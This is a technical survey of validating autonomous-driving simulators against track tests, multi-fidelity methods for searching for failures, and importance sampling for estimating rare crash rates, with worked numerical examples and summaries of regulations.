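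*Correlation of Software-in-the-Loop Simulation with Physical Testing for Autonomous Driving* (Fei, Andersson and Tingberg, 2024) compares trajectories in this way for CSPAS, Volvo Cars' in-house simulator. CSPAS tests the software that plans and controls the car's movements, and it assumes ideal sensors. The researchers ran the same software version in CSPAS and in a real car at the AstaZero test track, where a soft dummy car on a guided platform stood in for the other vehicle.

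They reported three scenarios. In the first, the car approached a stationary vehicle at 70 km/h. In the second, a cut-in, a vehicle travelling at 20 km/h moved in front of the car, which was travelling at 30 km/h. In the third, a cut-out, the vehicle ahead changed lanes on a bend and revealed a stationary vehicle.

Track runs never start in exactly the same way, so the researchers aligned the recordings by the distance to the other vehicle. They set the simulated car's speed to the average on the track and adjusted its sensor range to match what the real car had achieved. They then calculated the correlation between the simulated and real signals, and a relative error:

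relative error = √(Σ(mᵢ − gᵢ)² / Σmᵢ²)

Here mᵢ is the track measurement at moment i and gᵢ is the simulated value. The ranges below cover the individual track runs.

| Scenario | Track runs compared | Error in distance to the other vehicle | Error in speed | Error in forward acceleration or braking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stationary vehicle | 5 | 5–17% | 4–5% | 15–19% |
| Cut-in | 5 | 13–17% | 2–3% | 21–23% |
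| Cut-out | 4 | 8–44% | 4–9% | 21–37% |

Most of the correlations were above 0.9, but a high correlation is weak evidence of accuracy. If simulated braking were 20% too weak at every moment, its correlation with real braking would still be 1. The relative error would be 20%, on the border between "good" and "fair" in the scale that Fei and colleagues use. Yet a real car that brakes at 6 m/s² stops from 70 km/h in about 32 metres, and the simulated one would need 39. The relative error also doesn't show whether the simulated braking is too weak or too strong. Braking that is 20% too strong gives the same figure, but makes the car look safer than it is.

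The researchers used the same track runs to adjust the simulation and to judge it. Their results therefore show how closely the two cars match once the software has detected the other vehicle, but not whether CSPAS can predict when the software will detect it. Ciuffo and colleagues advise validating a simulator on different scenarios from those used to calibrate it.

Averaging can also hide a simulator's errors in unusual runs, where a crash is more likely than in an average run. Fei and colleagues attribute the largest cut-out errors to two poor runs on the track, and averaging all four runs reduces the distance error to 14%.

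Ciuffo and colleagues also suggest statistical tests such as the t-test:

t = (x̄ − μ₀)√N / s

where x̄ is the average of N track runs, s is their standard deviation and μ₀ is the simulated value. A large t is evidence that the simulator is wrong, but a small one doesn't prove it right. Suppose the stopping gap varies with a standard deviation of 0.5 metres. With five track runs, the test detects a difference at the usual 5% level only if it exceeds 0.62 metres. With three runs the threshold rises to 1.24 metres, so a manufacturer could make the test easier to pass by doing less testing. A stricter rule would require the whole confidence interval for the error to lie within the tolerance chosen at the start.

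Even a close match may not hold in other conditions, because two errors can cancel out. For example, a simulator might react 0.3 seconds too late but brake at 7.4 m/s² instead of the true 6. It would stop a car from 70 km/h in the right place, but from 110 km/h about five metres too soon. Ciuffo and colleagues therefore want manufacturers to validate the parts of a simulator separately as well as the whole. They also ask for explicit limits on the conditions in which the simulator is credible. The three Volvo scenarios, for instance, would not support a conclusion about motorway driving in heavy rain.

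### Why 99.99% agreement can mean very little

It is tempting to sum up a comparison of verdicts by how often the simulator and the track agree. For rare failures, this figure is almost useless. Suppose the system fails once in 10,000 runs in each environment, and half of those failures coincide. A million paired runs, in which both environments run the same scenario, would on average give these results:

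| | Fails on the track | Passes on the track |
|---|---|---|
| **Fails in simulation** | 50 | 50 |
| **Passes in simulation** | 50 | 999,850 |

The verdicts agree in 999,900 cases, or 99.99%. But a simulator that passed every run would agree with the track results just as often, because it would miss only the 100 failures on the track. If failures in the two environments were unrelated, the verdicts would still agree 99.98% of the time.

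Correlation is more informative. If both environments have failure rate p, and q is the probability that a scenario fails in both, the correlation between the verdicts is

ρ = (q − p²) / (p(1 − p)) = (0.00005 − 0.00000001) / (0.0001 × 0.9999) ≈ 0.5

The correlation would be 0 if the failures were unrelated and 1 if the verdicts were identical. At 0.5, this simulator is very useful for finding failures, since a scenario that fails in simulation has a one in two chance of failing on the track, compared with one in 10,000 for a random scenario. But the simulator misses half of the track failures, so a clean result in simulation is much less reassuring than the 99.99% figure implies.

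Nobody can do a million track runs, and a thousand randomly chosen pairs would most likely contain no failures. Testers can learn more by focusing on dangerous scenarios and comparing graded measures, such as minimum distance or impact speed, as well as verdicts. They should report missed failures and invented failures separately, because one may be far more common than the other. They also have to reweight the results by the exposure distribution before applying them to ordinary driving.

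### What the EU and UN rules require

Both the EU and the UN require manufacturers to show that their simulations are credible, but neither sets a minimum accuracy. The EU's rules for driverless vehicles date from 2022 and are available on EUR-Lex, the EU's legal database. They require manufacturers to write a "simulation handbook" about their toolchain, the set of programs they use together for virtual testing. The manufacturer has to:

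- explain what the toolchain is for, its assumptions and limitations, and why the tolerance between simulated and real results is acceptable;
- keep every version that produced data for approval, and trace each result to the version and settings behind it;
- check the code for flaws and estimate numerical errors, such as those from rounding;
- vary the inputs to find out which ones affect the results most;
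- compare the simulation with real measurements in scenarios that cover as much of the intended operating domain as possible;
- estimate how uncertainty in the data and models affects the results, and add safety margins where necessary;
- document the training of the people who validate and use the toolchain.

The approval authority assesses this evidence and may run its own physical tests to check the toolchain. It can't approve a vehicle on simulation alone and must conduct or witness a minimum set of track and road tests.

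No finite set of validation scenarios can guarantee that the toolchain performs the same way outside them, although one provision calls for enough scenarios to ensure this. Ciuffo and colleagues more realistically advise stating how far the simulation extrapolates beyond the validated conditions.

*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* amended the rules in March 2026. It adds requirements and tests for automated valet parking at up to 30 km/h but leaves the provisions on simulation unchanged. The European Commission intends to remove the limit on how many valet-parking vehicles manufacturers can sell, currently 1,500 of each type a year, so the same kind of simulation evidence may soon support much larger fleets.

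The UN's vehicle-regulation forum adopted Regulation No. 185 on automated driving in June 2026, according to GlobalAutoRegs, a website that tracks vehicle rules. The forum also drafted a companion text for countries such as the US, where manufacturers certify their own vehicles. Under that draft, authorities would assess whether each test environment is suitable and could demand demonstrations, audits or more tests, according to a summary by the law firm Sidley, *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026). A proposal summarised in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026) would explicitly require the scope and limitations of every simulation toolchain to be documented.

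Elliot London writes in *Simulation Just Became a Legal Requirement* that the draft would also require manufacturers to document assumptions, sources of uncertainty and numerical errors, and to explain any differences between simulated and real results. The draft sets no fixed level of fidelity, but calls for better simulation where the risk is greater. London works for the simulator company rFpro, which stands to gain from stricter requirements.

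The Alliance for Automotive Innovation (2026), which represents the US car industry, supported the draft as a whole but called its simulation requirements "extremely prescriptive". It objected that they cover even the qualifications of individual staff but set no clear benchmark for how much validation is enough.

The complaint about the missing benchmark is fair, because manufacturers can't tell in advance when they have done enough. But a single required score could make matters worse. For example, a rule that required 99.99% agreement would accept the simulator that never reports a failure. London also points out that accuracy depends on how the user configures a simulator, which makes toolchains hard to compare. A useful benchmark would need to specify the quantity, the scenarios and the tolerance. UN experts are still working on related questions. GlobalAutoRegs' summary of a workshop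 on letting virtual tests replace physical ones in other vehicle regulations lists credibility levels, uncertainties and safety margins among the unresolved issues.

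## Finding failures cheaply and confirming them at high fidelity

The same scenario can be safe in one simulator and unsafe in another, so testers who search for failures in a faster, less detailed simulator have to check the results in a more detailed one. Running the whole search in the detailed simulator avoids this problem but is often too slow. Several methods divide the work between the two, and they differ mainly in their assumptions about how the simulators' results are related.

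### Adaptive stress testing

Adaptive stress testing looks for the most likely way for a system to fail. It uses reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error to earn a high reward. Likelihood matters because testers learn little from merely finding a crash. As Lee, Mengshoel and colleagues (2018) explain in *Adaptive Stress Testing*, an oncoming driver can hit almost any car by swerving into its lane at the last moment. They applied the method to prototypes of ACAS X, a collision-avoidance system for aircraft, and reported the results to its developers. They also describe a variant, useful for checking software updates, that looks for cases where one version of a system fails and another doesn't.

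Koren, Alsaif and colleagues (2019), in *Adaptive Stress Testing for Autonomous Vehicles*, applied the method to a simulated car approaching a crosswalk. At each time step, the search program sets the pedestrian's acceleration and the errors in the car's measurements of the pedestrian's position and speed. The simulator moves the scene forward one step and reports whether a collision has occurred and how unusual the chosen values were. Among runs that end in a collision, the program in principle maximises

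Σ log P(aₜ | sₜ)

where aₜ is the set of values chosen at step t and sₜ is the state of the simulation. Adding logarithms is equivalent to multiplying probabilities, so the highest total belongs to the most likely collision.

Early runs rarely end in a collision, so the score must also reflect how close each one came. A run without a collision loses 10,000 points, plus 1,000 for every metre between the car and the pedestrian at the end. This penalty is 13,000 points at three metres and 11,000 at one metre, so the search moves towards collisions. Every run also loses log(1 + M) points at each step, where M measures how far the chosen values are from the expected ones. Runs that end in a collision incur only this second penalty. Over 50 steps, it totals 69 points if M = 3 throughout and 35 if M = 1, so the search moves towards less contrived collisions.

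The car in this study ignored pedestrians until they were in the road, and the search found collisions that resulted from this. But which failure is "most likely" depends on the pedestrian model. The model used here assumes that people on average keep walking at the same speed whatever the car does, whereas real pedestrians might stop when they see it coming.

### The backward algorithm

Reinforcement learning can take thousands of runs, which is expensive at high fidelity. For the braking scenario described at the start, Koren and colleagues therefore searched in a low-fidelity simulator first and used the collision they found as a demonstration for the high-fidelity search. They adapted the backward algorithm, which Salimans and Chen had developed to learn a video game from a single demonstration. The combined method works as follows:

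1. Find a collision in the low-fidelity simulator with adaptive stress testing.
2. Replay the same actions in the high-fidelity simulator and record the run, even if it no longer ends in a collision.
3. Start new runs ten steps before the end of the recording, and train the program to cause a collision from there.
4. Each time it succeeds, move the starting point back four steps and continue training.
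5. If it fails for a set number of training rounds, move the starting point back anyway. After five such moves in a row, reject the candidate as a false alarm.

Starting near the end makes the first problem easy because only a few actions have to be right. It also keeps the early runs short, so rejecting many of the false alarms takes little computation.

The researchers tested the method on four artificial differences between simulators. The table counts the simulation steps needed to find a collision.

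| What the low-fidelity simulator changes | Low-fidelity steps | High-fidelity steps, training from scratch | High-fidelity steps, reusing the low-fidelity network | Steps for a search entirely at high fidelity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time steps of 0.5 s instead of 0.1 s | 25,600 | 19,760 | 15,230 | 44,800 |
| Values rounded to one decimal place | 57,200 | 13,320 | 2,840 | 46,800 |
| No filtering of noisy measurements | 112,000 | 18,600 | 2,750 | 44,800 |
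| No simulated laser scanner | 100,000 | 6,330 | Not possible | 135,000 |

Whether this saves time depends on how long a low-fidelity step takes relative to a high-fidelity one. In the third case, training from scratch saves time only if a low-fidelity step takes less than about 23% as long as a high-fidelity one. In the last case, it would save time even if both took equally long. Reusing the network trained at low fidelity saved more steps than training from scratch in the first three cases, but in other trials it found no failure where training from scratch did.

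The researchers also tried the method in DriveSim, a detailed commercial simulator from Nvidia, where it found a collision in 4,060 steps over ten hours. They report no direct search in DriveSim for comparison, but 44,800 steps at that speed would take about four and a half days. The car still used the same simple driving model, so the trial shows that the method can run in an industrial simulator but does not show that it can find faults in industrial driving software.

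The backward algorithm assumes that a high-fidelity failure lies close to the low-fidelity one. If a camera loses sight of a pedestrian against a low sun, a simulator without cameras may produce no similar failure to start from. Koren and colleagues acknowledge that concentrating on low-fidelity failures could make such cases harder to find.

### Moving information in both directions

The backward algorithm passes information only from the low-fidelity simulator to the high-fidelity one. *Black-Box Safety Validation of Autonomous Systems* (Beard and Baheri, 2022) presents a method that also passes information back. The program counts how often it has tried each action in each situation, and treats the outcome as known after enough tries. It starts in the lowest-fidelity simulator and moves up a level after ten known outcomes in a row. After five unknown outcomes in a row, it can move back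 down if the lower-fidelity simulator hasn't covered the current situation either. High-fidelity results replace the low-fidelity simulator's estimates, which makes later planning at low fidelity more accurate.

This method assumes the user can set a limit on how much the value of an action differs between simulators. Beard and Baheri tested it on a grid of 16 squares, where one player tries to block or collide with another. The low-fidelity version leaves out puddles that usually stop a player from moving. Early in the search, the method found up to six times as many failures per sample as a search using only the high-fidelity simulator, but the advantage disappeared once the searches converged. The limit was 1,250 points in a game where causing a failure earned 50, so the experiment hardly tested what happens when the limit is wrong.

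### Multi-fidelity Bayesian optimisation

Bayesian optimisation suits simulations that are too expensive to run often. It fits a statistical model to the scenarios tested so far, predicts the results of others along with the uncertainty, and uses these predictions to choose the next test. Shahrooei, Kochenderfer and Baheri (2024), in *Optimizing Falsification for Learning-Based Control Systems*, extend this to several simulators. They measure a safety margin, which is negative when the system fails, and assume that the margins at two fidelity levels have this relationship:

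high-fidelity margin = η × low-fidelity margin + gap(x)

The constant η describes the overall trend, and gap(x) is a correction that varies with the scenario x. The program estimates both from initial data that include paired runs. Suppose η is 0.9 and a car keeps a margin of two metres in the low-fidelity simulator. If the correction is −0.3 metres at low speed, the predicted high-fidelity margin is 1.5 metres. If it is −2.5 metres at high speed, the predicted margin is −0.7 metres, a failure that the low-fidelity simulator doesn't show.

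The program then chooses the scenario and simulator that offer the most expected information about the worst case per unit of resources used. In the highway test, a high-fidelity run counted as using 14.5 times the resources of a low-fidelity one. If the high-fidelity run offered only four times as much expected information, the program would choose the low-fidelity run.

Compared with Bayesian optimisation at high fidelity alone, this approach reduced the cost of each confirmed failure by 18–26% on the highway and 61–70% at a roundabout, depending on whether the researchers used two or three fidelity levels. For merging traffic, the reduction was 3% with one number of levels and 58% with the other. The cost formula includes how similar the simulators' trajectories are as well as computing time, so these percentages don't measure savings in computing time alone. The simulators differed in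 fairly small ways. On the highway, the lowest-fidelity one had 23 cars instead of 25, updated 11 times a second instead of 15, and gave the car being tested noisy measurements.

Shahrooei and colleagues admit that a linear relationship may be too simple for complex systems. Margins can change abruptly, for example when slightly dimmer light makes a detector miss a pedestrian. A smooth correction fitted to a few paired runs could easily miss such a jump.

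### Learning the simulator settings

A detailed simulator may have dozens of settings, which makes it hard to decide what a "low-fidelity" version should leave out. *SAVME* (Schlichting, Boord and colleagues, 2023) searches for fast settings and dangerous scenarios at the same time. It uses a commercial driving simulator with 16 adjustable settings, including shadows, camera range, laser reflections and the number of updates per second.

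During training, the program runs each scenario at full fidelity and again with experimental settings. A group of settings succeeds if both runs give the same verdict and the experimental one takes no more than, say, 30% as long as the full-fidelity one. Scenario values succeed if the car fails at full fidelity. The program tallies successes separately for each value of each setting, and usually picks values with good records while still trying uncertain ones.

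After 500 training rounds on eight types of crash, the method found failures almost 18 times as fast as random scenarios run at full fidelity. The share of runs that ended in failure rose from 17% to 74%, a factor of about 4.4, and each run took a quarter of the time. A good search at full fidelity could also have raised the failure share, so the simulator settings themselves account only for the factor of about four from shorter runs. Starting with those settings also sped up learning by 50–100% on two new types of crash.

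SAVME assumes that each setting affects the result independently, which may be wrong. For instance, removing shadows might matter only when the lighting is also simplified. Its measure of agreement also counts settings that hide every failure as successful whenever the car passes at full fidelity. Training on dangerous scenarios reduces this problem but doesn't remove it.

In *Joint Falsification and Fidelity Settings Optimization for Validation of Safety-Critical Systems*, Baheri and Kochenderfer (2023) show mathematically that this kind of joint search converges under certain conditions, one of which is that safety margins change smoothly. That condition is doubtful for perception systems, which can lose an object after a small change in an image.

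### SimFusion

Predicting whether two simulators will agree may be easier than predicting the result of either one. In *SimFusion*, Sorokin, Dinler and colleagues (2026) ran 592 scenarios in both a low-fidelity and a high-fidelity simulator, then trained a classifier to predict from a scenario's parameters, such as the speeds of the car and the pedestrian, whether the two verdicts would match.

During the search, a genetic algorithm creates new scenarios by combining and altering the most dangerous ones found so far. A scenario runs at low fidelity if the classifier's estimated probability of agreement is above 0.8, and at high fidelity otherwise. The researchers reran every low-fidelity failure at high fidelity before counting it.

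The study tested two driving systems. Autoware Mini, which the University of Tartu uses on a Lexus, ran in CARLA and in a simple simulator that supplies perfect object positions. FrenetiX, which the Technical University of Munich uses on a Volkswagen van, ran in the detailed simulator BeamNG.tech and the 2D simulator CommonRoad. The simulators agreed on 78.5% of scenarios for Autoware Mini and 62.3% for FrenetiX, mostly because the car passed in both. The car failed in both simulators in only 1.7% of scenarios.

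The researchers compared SimFusion with searches that used each simulator alone and with a search that used a surrogate, a statistical model that predicts the safety score. The surrogate search skips the simulation when the prediction is sufficiently certain. They repeated each search six times. The whole study took more than 27,000 simulation runs and about 480 hours. The table gives the average number of confirmed failures per search.

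| Scenario | Search time | Low fidelity only | High fidelity only | Surrogate | SimFusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pedestrian crossing (Autoware Mini) | 3 hours | 17 | 76 | 164 | 247 |
| Cut-in (Autoware Mini) | 2.5 hours | 0 | 129 | 88 | 177 |
| Highway lane change (FrenetiX) | 6 hours | 6 | 16 | 37 | 44 |

On average, SimFusion found 2.1 times as many confirmed failures as high-fidelity testing alone, with 31% fewer high-fidelity runs. The ratio ranged from 1.4 for cut-ins to 3.2 for pedestrians. Not all of these failures were dangerous, because stopping more than two metres from its goal also counted as a failure for FrenetiX. Many may also have been near-copies of one another. SimFusion's pedestrian failures covered 94% of the known groups of similar failures, compared with 60% for high-fidelity testing, but were spread much less evenly among them.

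Faster runs explain just part of the gain. The low-fidelity simulators were only 1.8 to 4 times faster, and SimFusion still ran about three in five scenarios at high fidelity. In the cut-in scenario, it completed slightly fewer tests than the high-fidelity search, but 58% of its tests found failures, compared with 40% for the high-fidelity search.

Most of SimFusion's benefit seems to come from mixing the simulators. Sorokin and colleagues credit the classifier, because SimFusion found 17% more failures than random routing between the simulators for Autoware Mini and 22% more for FrenetiX, but those margins are small compared with the total gain. If the 22% applies to the average in the table, random routing found about 36 lane-change failures per search, still more than twice as many as high-fidelity testing alone. The researchers suggest that each simulator leads the search to different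 scenarios.

The classifier's F1 scores, which account for both missed and mistaken predictions, are consistent with this interpretation. They were 0.87, 0.86 and 0.75 for the three scenarios. If these scores are for predicting agreement, a rule that always predicted agreement would score about 0.88 for Autoware Mini and 0.77 for FrenetiX.

SimFusion also requires collecting paired runs in advance, which took 7.4 hours for Autoware Mini. Spread over six pedestrian searches, this raised the average time per confirmed failure from 44 to 62 seconds, still far below the 142 seconds of high-fidelity testing. For a single three-hour search, the average would be about 152 seconds, slightly worse than using CARLA alone. The method saves time only if testers reuse the classifier, and a major software update could change where the simulators agree.

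### How MFBO-Drive's 16.8% gain differs

In *Multi-Fidelity Bayesian Optimization for Simulation Based Autonomous Driving Systems Testing*, Osikowicz, McMinn and colleagues (2026) use a single simulator, MetaDrive, and vary only its frame rate, which can be 10, 20, 30 or 60 updates per simulated second. Their program, MFBO-Drive, uses a form of multi-fidelity Bayesian optimisation to pick a scenario that looks promising at 60 updates per second, then runs it at the lowest rate predicted to give nearly the same driving score. It forces some runs to the highest rate because an earlier version relied too much on low-rate runs and settled on misleading scenarios.

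The method assumes that frame rate makes little difference in most scenarios and that a model can predict the exceptions. The first assumption held in MetaDrive, where the score changed by less than 0.05 on a scale of 0 to 1 from one frame rate to the next in 92.5% of 1,000 random scenarios. The researchers found no obvious feature that distinguished the other scenarios.

The 16.8% gain measures how quickly the search approaches the worst of 100,000 scenarios. At each point in the budget, the researchers measured how far the search still was from that scenario's score, and added up these gaps. The total was 16.8% lower for MFBO-Drive than for Bayesian optimisation run only at the highest frame rate. MFBO-Drive was clearly ahead early on, but by halfway through the budget the difference was no longer statistically significant, and both methods ended with similar results.

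This figure isn't comparable to SimFusion's 2.1, which counts confirmed failures. SimFusion's problem was also harder, because its simulators differed in sensors and physics as well as speed. MFBO-Drive would suit a tester who needs one very bad scenario quickly, while SimFusion collects many failures to investigate.

### False alarms and missed failures

A false alarm is a scenario that fails at low fidelity but passes at high fidelity. Rerunning the scenario in the better simulator exposes the false alarm, so it usually wastes only some computing time. The backward algorithm limits this waste by stopping after five unsuccessful moves, but it may then reject a real failure that looks different at high fidelity.

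A missed failure is a scenario that passes at low fidelity but fails at high fidelity. It is worse than a false alarm because the test log shows only another pass, so nobody has a reason to rerun the scenario. If the low-fidelity run shows a comfortable safety margin, a genetic algorithm will also discard the scenario and stop exploring similar ones, which may fail for the same reason.

In the cut-in tests, six low-fidelity searches tried 3,675 scenarios without finding a single failure that CARLA confirmed, while the high-fidelity searches found an average of 129 each. A team with only the low-fidelity simulator might have concluded that its car handled cut-ins well.

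Testers can detect missed failures by rerunning a random sample of low-fidelity passes at high fidelity. When Sorokin and colleagues did this with scenarios that SimFusion had run only at low fidelity, 20% of the sampled pedestrian passes failed, as did 16% of the FrenetiX passes. SimFusion ran about 170 pedestrian scenarios per search at low fidelity, so it may have missed up to 34 failures while finding 247. Even if 60 rerun passes produced no failures, the share of missed failures could still be as high as 5%, by the rule of three.

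These checks only compare one simulator with another, so testers still have to validate the high-fidelity one against real measurements.

### Why the count gives no failure rate

The share of tests that fail depends heavily on how the search chooses them. In the pedestrian scenario, confirmed failures made up 2.5% of the tests in the low-fidelity search, 21% in the high-fidelity search and 60% in SimFusion. All three searches tested the same software, and CARLA confirmed the failures each time. Even among the six SimFusion searches, the share ranged from 39% to 76%.

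A longer search would find more failures even if the car were no more dangerous. Lee and colleagues note that search methods of this kind generally can't prove that failures are absent, so finding none wouldn't prove the car safe either. Koren and colleagues add that adaptive stress testing isn't designed to estimate the total probability of failure. Starting from low-fidelity failures could make such an estimate far too low if other failures occur in the detailed simulator.

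To turn the results into a failure rate, a tester would need to know how likely the search was to choose each scenario and how often that scenario occurs in real use. The first probability is hard to calculate for a genetic algorithm, because each generation of scenarios depends on the results of the previous one. Importance sampling avoids this problem by drawing scenarios from a known distribution.

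## Estimating how often rare failures occur

Importance sampling and splitting can both cut the number of runs needed to estimate a failure rate by a factor of hundreds or thousands, but both can also produce a precise estimate that is badly wrong.

### The weighted estimate

The failure rate is p = ∫ I(x) f(x) dx, where I(x) is 1 for scenarios in which the system fails and f(x) is the exposure distribution. Multiplying and dividing by a second distribution, q(x), leaves the integral unchanged:

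p = ∫ I(x) [f(x)/q(x)] q(x) dx

The tester now draws scenarios from q, the proposal distribution. The ratio w(x) = f(x)/q(x) is the scenario's weight. If the proposal produces a scenario 100 times as often as real traffic does, a failure in that scenario counts as a hundredth of a failure. After n runs, the estimate is

p̂ = (1/n) Σ I(xᵢ) w(xᵢ)

Over many repetitions, the estimate averages out to the integral above, so it is unbiased. This only requires that the proposal give nonzero probability to every scenario in which the system can fail.

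The ideal proposal would draw only failures, in proportion to how often they occur in real use:

q*(x) = I(x) f(x) / p

Every weight would then equal p, and a single run would give the exact answer. But the formula for q* contains p, which the tester is trying to find, and drawing from q* requires knowing in advance which scenarios fail. Practical methods try to approximate q*.

### A braking example

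Suppose a car travelling at 54 km/h, or 15 m/s, approaches a pedestrian standing in the road 45 metres ahead. It brakes at 7.5 m/s² and needs 15 metres to stop. That leaves 30 metres, or two seconds, for the software to detect the pedestrian. Only the detection delay x varies. In real use it averages 0.2 seconds and follows an exponential distribution, f(x) = 5e^(−5x), so long delays are increasingly rare. The car hits the pedestrian if the delay exceeds two seconds, which happens with probability

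p = e^(−10) ≈ 0.000045

or 4.5 times in 100,000 encounters. About 96% of tests with 1,000 plain runs would contain no collision at all.

Now let the tester draws come from an exponential distribution with an average delay of two seconds, q(x) = 0.5e^(−0.5x). About 37% of runs end in a collision, and the weight is w(x) = 10e^(−4.5x). A collision after a two-second delay has a weight of about 0.0012, and one after three seconds has a weight of only 0.000014. A typical test of 1,000 runs contains 368 collisions with an average weight of 0.000123, which gives

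p̂ = 368 × 0.000123 / 1,000 ≈ 0.000045

The error depends on how much the weights vary:

relative error = √((E[I(x) w(x)²]/p² − 1)/n)

The ratio E[I(x) w(x)²]/p² is 14.3 here, so 1,000 runs give a relative error of 11.5%. Plain sampling would need about 1.65 million runs to match that.

### Effective sample size and missed failures

Effective sample size is the number of ordinary, unweighted runs that would be as informative as the weighted ones. The course notes *Monte Carlo Integration and Variance Reduction* define it as n/(1 + Var(w)), which comes to 190 for the 1,000 braking runs. That figure includes the harmless runs, however. For a failure rate it is more useful to calculate it from the failures alone:

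effective number of failures = (Σw)² / Σw²

The effective number of failures equals the actual number if all the weights are equal, and is close to 1 if one weight is much larger than the rest. The 368 weighted collisions carry about as much information as 70 unweighted ones, and 1/√70 is 12%, in line with the rule for plain sampling.

The effective sample size can be large even when the proposal doesn't cover every way of failing. Suppose the road has black ice in one encounter in 5,000, and the car never stops in time on ice. The true failure rate is then 24.5 per 100,000. A tester who hasn't thought of ice lengthens the detection delays but leaves ice at its natural frequency. There is an 82% chance that 1,000 runs include no ice. In that case, the tester will report about 4.5 failures per 100,000 with a relative error of 12%, when the true rate is more than five times as high. The effective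 number of failures is still about 70, because the calculation uses only the failures that occurred.

One icy run can also push the estimate far too high. If its detection delay is very short, its weight is nearly 10, and that run alone adds almost one percentage point to the estimated failure rate. The estimate is unbiased only in the sense that these errors cancel over a great many tests, and the tester normally has just one.

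A proposal can also fail by being too narrow. Owen (2018) warns in the lecture *Monte Carlo* that importance sampling can make an intractable problem easy but can also give infinite variance. In the braking example, a bell curve centred on two seconds with a standard deviation of 0.1 seconds would make half the runs end in a collision, but it falls off much faster than the exponential distribution, so the longest delays receive enormous weights. A collision at 2.5 seconds would count 22,000 times as much as one at two seconds. Delays over 2.3 seconds cause 22% of the real collisions, but the proposal would produce such a delay only about once in 740 runs.

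Hesterberg (1995), in *Weighted Average Importance Sampling and Defensive Mixture Distributions*, recommends drawing some of the cases from the original distribution, f. If 10% of them come from f, no weight can exceed 10, so the variance is finite. This "defensive mixture" limits the damage from a bad proposal but doesn't find failures that the proposal misses. If the rest of the proposal left out ice, the 100 runs drawn from f in a test of 1,000 would have only a 2% chance of including it.

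A ceiling on the weights also allows formal guarantees for a limited number of runs, which *Importance Sampling for Statistical Certification of Viable Initial Sets* (2026) aims to provide. Such guarantees can be very loose for rare failures. With weights of up to 10 and 1,000 runs, Hoeffding's inequality, a standard tool, gives 95% confidence only that the true failure rate is less than 39 percentage points above the estimate.

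Knowing beforehand how an agent can fail helps in estimating how often it will. The handbook chapter *An Introduction to Rare Event Simulation and Importance Sampling* describes using the likeliest failures to choose the proposal distribution, and notes that approximate knowledge of them may be enough because random sampling also covers nearby cases. Adaptive stress testing searches for these likeliest failures. A tester could then build the proposal from several distributions, one around each kind of failure found, and add a share of ordinary cases.

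### The cross-entropy method

The cross-entropy method fits a proposal automatically. The tester chooses a family of distributions, such as exponential ones with different averages, and a graded danger score. The method then works as follows:

1. Draw a batch of scenarios from the current proposal, starting with the exposure distribution.
2. Keep the most dangerous tenth, or another chosen fraction.
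3. Weight each of these by f/q, so that scenarios common in real use count for more.
4. Fit a new proposal to the weighted cases.
5. Repeat until the retained cases are all real failures, then draw a fresh sample for the estimate.

Each fit selects the proposal q in the chosen family that is closest to q*, the ideal proposal for the current danger threshold. The closest proposal is the one with the smallest Kullback–Leibler divergence, ∫ q*(x) log(q*(x)/q(x)) dx, a standard measure of how much one distribution differs from another.

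In the braking example, fitting an exponential distribution means taking the weighted average of the retained delays. In the first batch, the longest tenth of delays exceed 0.46 seconds and average 0.66. A proposal with that average produces a second batch whose longest tenth exceed 1.52 seconds, with a weighted average of 1.72. In the third batch, more than a tenth of delays exceed two seconds, so the method keeps all the collisions and fits an average of 2.2 seconds, close to the best possible value of 2.1 for an exponential proposal. This takes three batches of 1,000 runs, though a real fit would vary a little from these averages.

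The method would still miss the ice, because the first batch would probably contain none and later batches concentrate on long delays. A more flexible family of proposal distributions can help. *Failure Probability Estimation for Black-Box Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Importance Sampling Proposals* (2024) lets the proposal change with the simulation's state during a run, and reports more accurate estimates than its baseline methods on four test systems.

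### An early test on end-to-end driving

*Scalable End-to-End Autonomous Vehicle Testing via Rare-event Simulation* (O'Kelly, Sinha and colleagues, 2018) applied the cross-entropy method to complete driving systems, from sensor input to steering and braking. It simulated six cars on two kilometres of Interstate 80 in California, one driven by the system under test and five by neural networks trained to imitate drivers in traffic videos. The proposal could change the five cars' starting positions, angles and speeds, as well as 404 parameters of their driving style.

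An event counted as dangerous if the time to collision, measured from the centre of the test car, fell below a threshold. The researchers first tested a system that relied mainly on a laser scanner. They checked the estimates against 1.3 million plain runs. The table shows dangerous events per million runs, with standard errors.

| Threshold | 1.3 million plain runs | 100,000 cross-entropy runs | 100,000 plain runs |
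|---|---|---|---|
| 0.14 s | 12.4 ± 3.1 | 19.8 ± 8.9 | 20 ± 14.1 |
| 0.15 s | 80.6 ± 7.9 | 66.1 ± 15 | 100 ± 31.6 |
| 0.19 s | 1,330 ± 32 | 1,080 ± 95 | 1,320 ± 115 |
| 0.20 s | 1,860 ± 38 | 1,640 ± 140 | 1,850 ± 136 |

Importance sampling helped with the rarest events but made little difference at the 0.20-second threshold. O'Kelly and colleagues report that it produced 2 to 20 times as many rare events as plain sampling. That comparison excludes the 500,000 runs (100 batches of 5,000) used to fit the proposal. At the 0.14-second threshold, using all 600,000 runs for plain sampling would have given about half the standard error.

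The method did better with a second system, which drove from camera images and ran about 15 times more slowly in simulation. Fitting took only 20,000 runs, and the learned proposal produced up to 18 times as many dangerous events. It placed the surrounding cars to box in the test car and made those behind it 20% faster.

The checks also hint that some failures were missed. The cross-entropy estimate at 0.19 seconds was 19% below the large baseline, a gap of about 2.5 standard errors. For the camera-based system, all four estimates were 33–56% lower than those from 50,000 plain runs. These comparisons are not independent, because the thresholds overlap, and the plain estimates for the camera-based system are imprecise. Still, an incomplete proposal would produce low estimates like these.

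### Learned adversarial traffic

Longer drives make the weights harder to control. When a run contains many decisions by other drivers, its weight is a product:

w = Π f(uₜ | sₜ)/q(uₜ | sₜ)

where uₜ is what the other vehicles do at step t and sₜ is the traffic situation. Suppose each factor is equally likely to be 0.8 or 1.2. That sounds harmless, but after 100 steps, or ten seconds at ten decisions a second, 1,000 runs have an effective sample size of only about 20.

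Feng, Sun and colleagues kept most of the factors at exactly 1 in *Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles* (*Nature*, 2023). The simulated traffic behaves naturally until a dangerous situation develops. The program then picks the most critical nearby vehicle, and a neural network sets the probability that it makes an adversarial move, such as a close cut-in. They trained the network only on the critical moments, which meant skipping 99.78% of the time steps in 400-metre drives on a two-lane highway.

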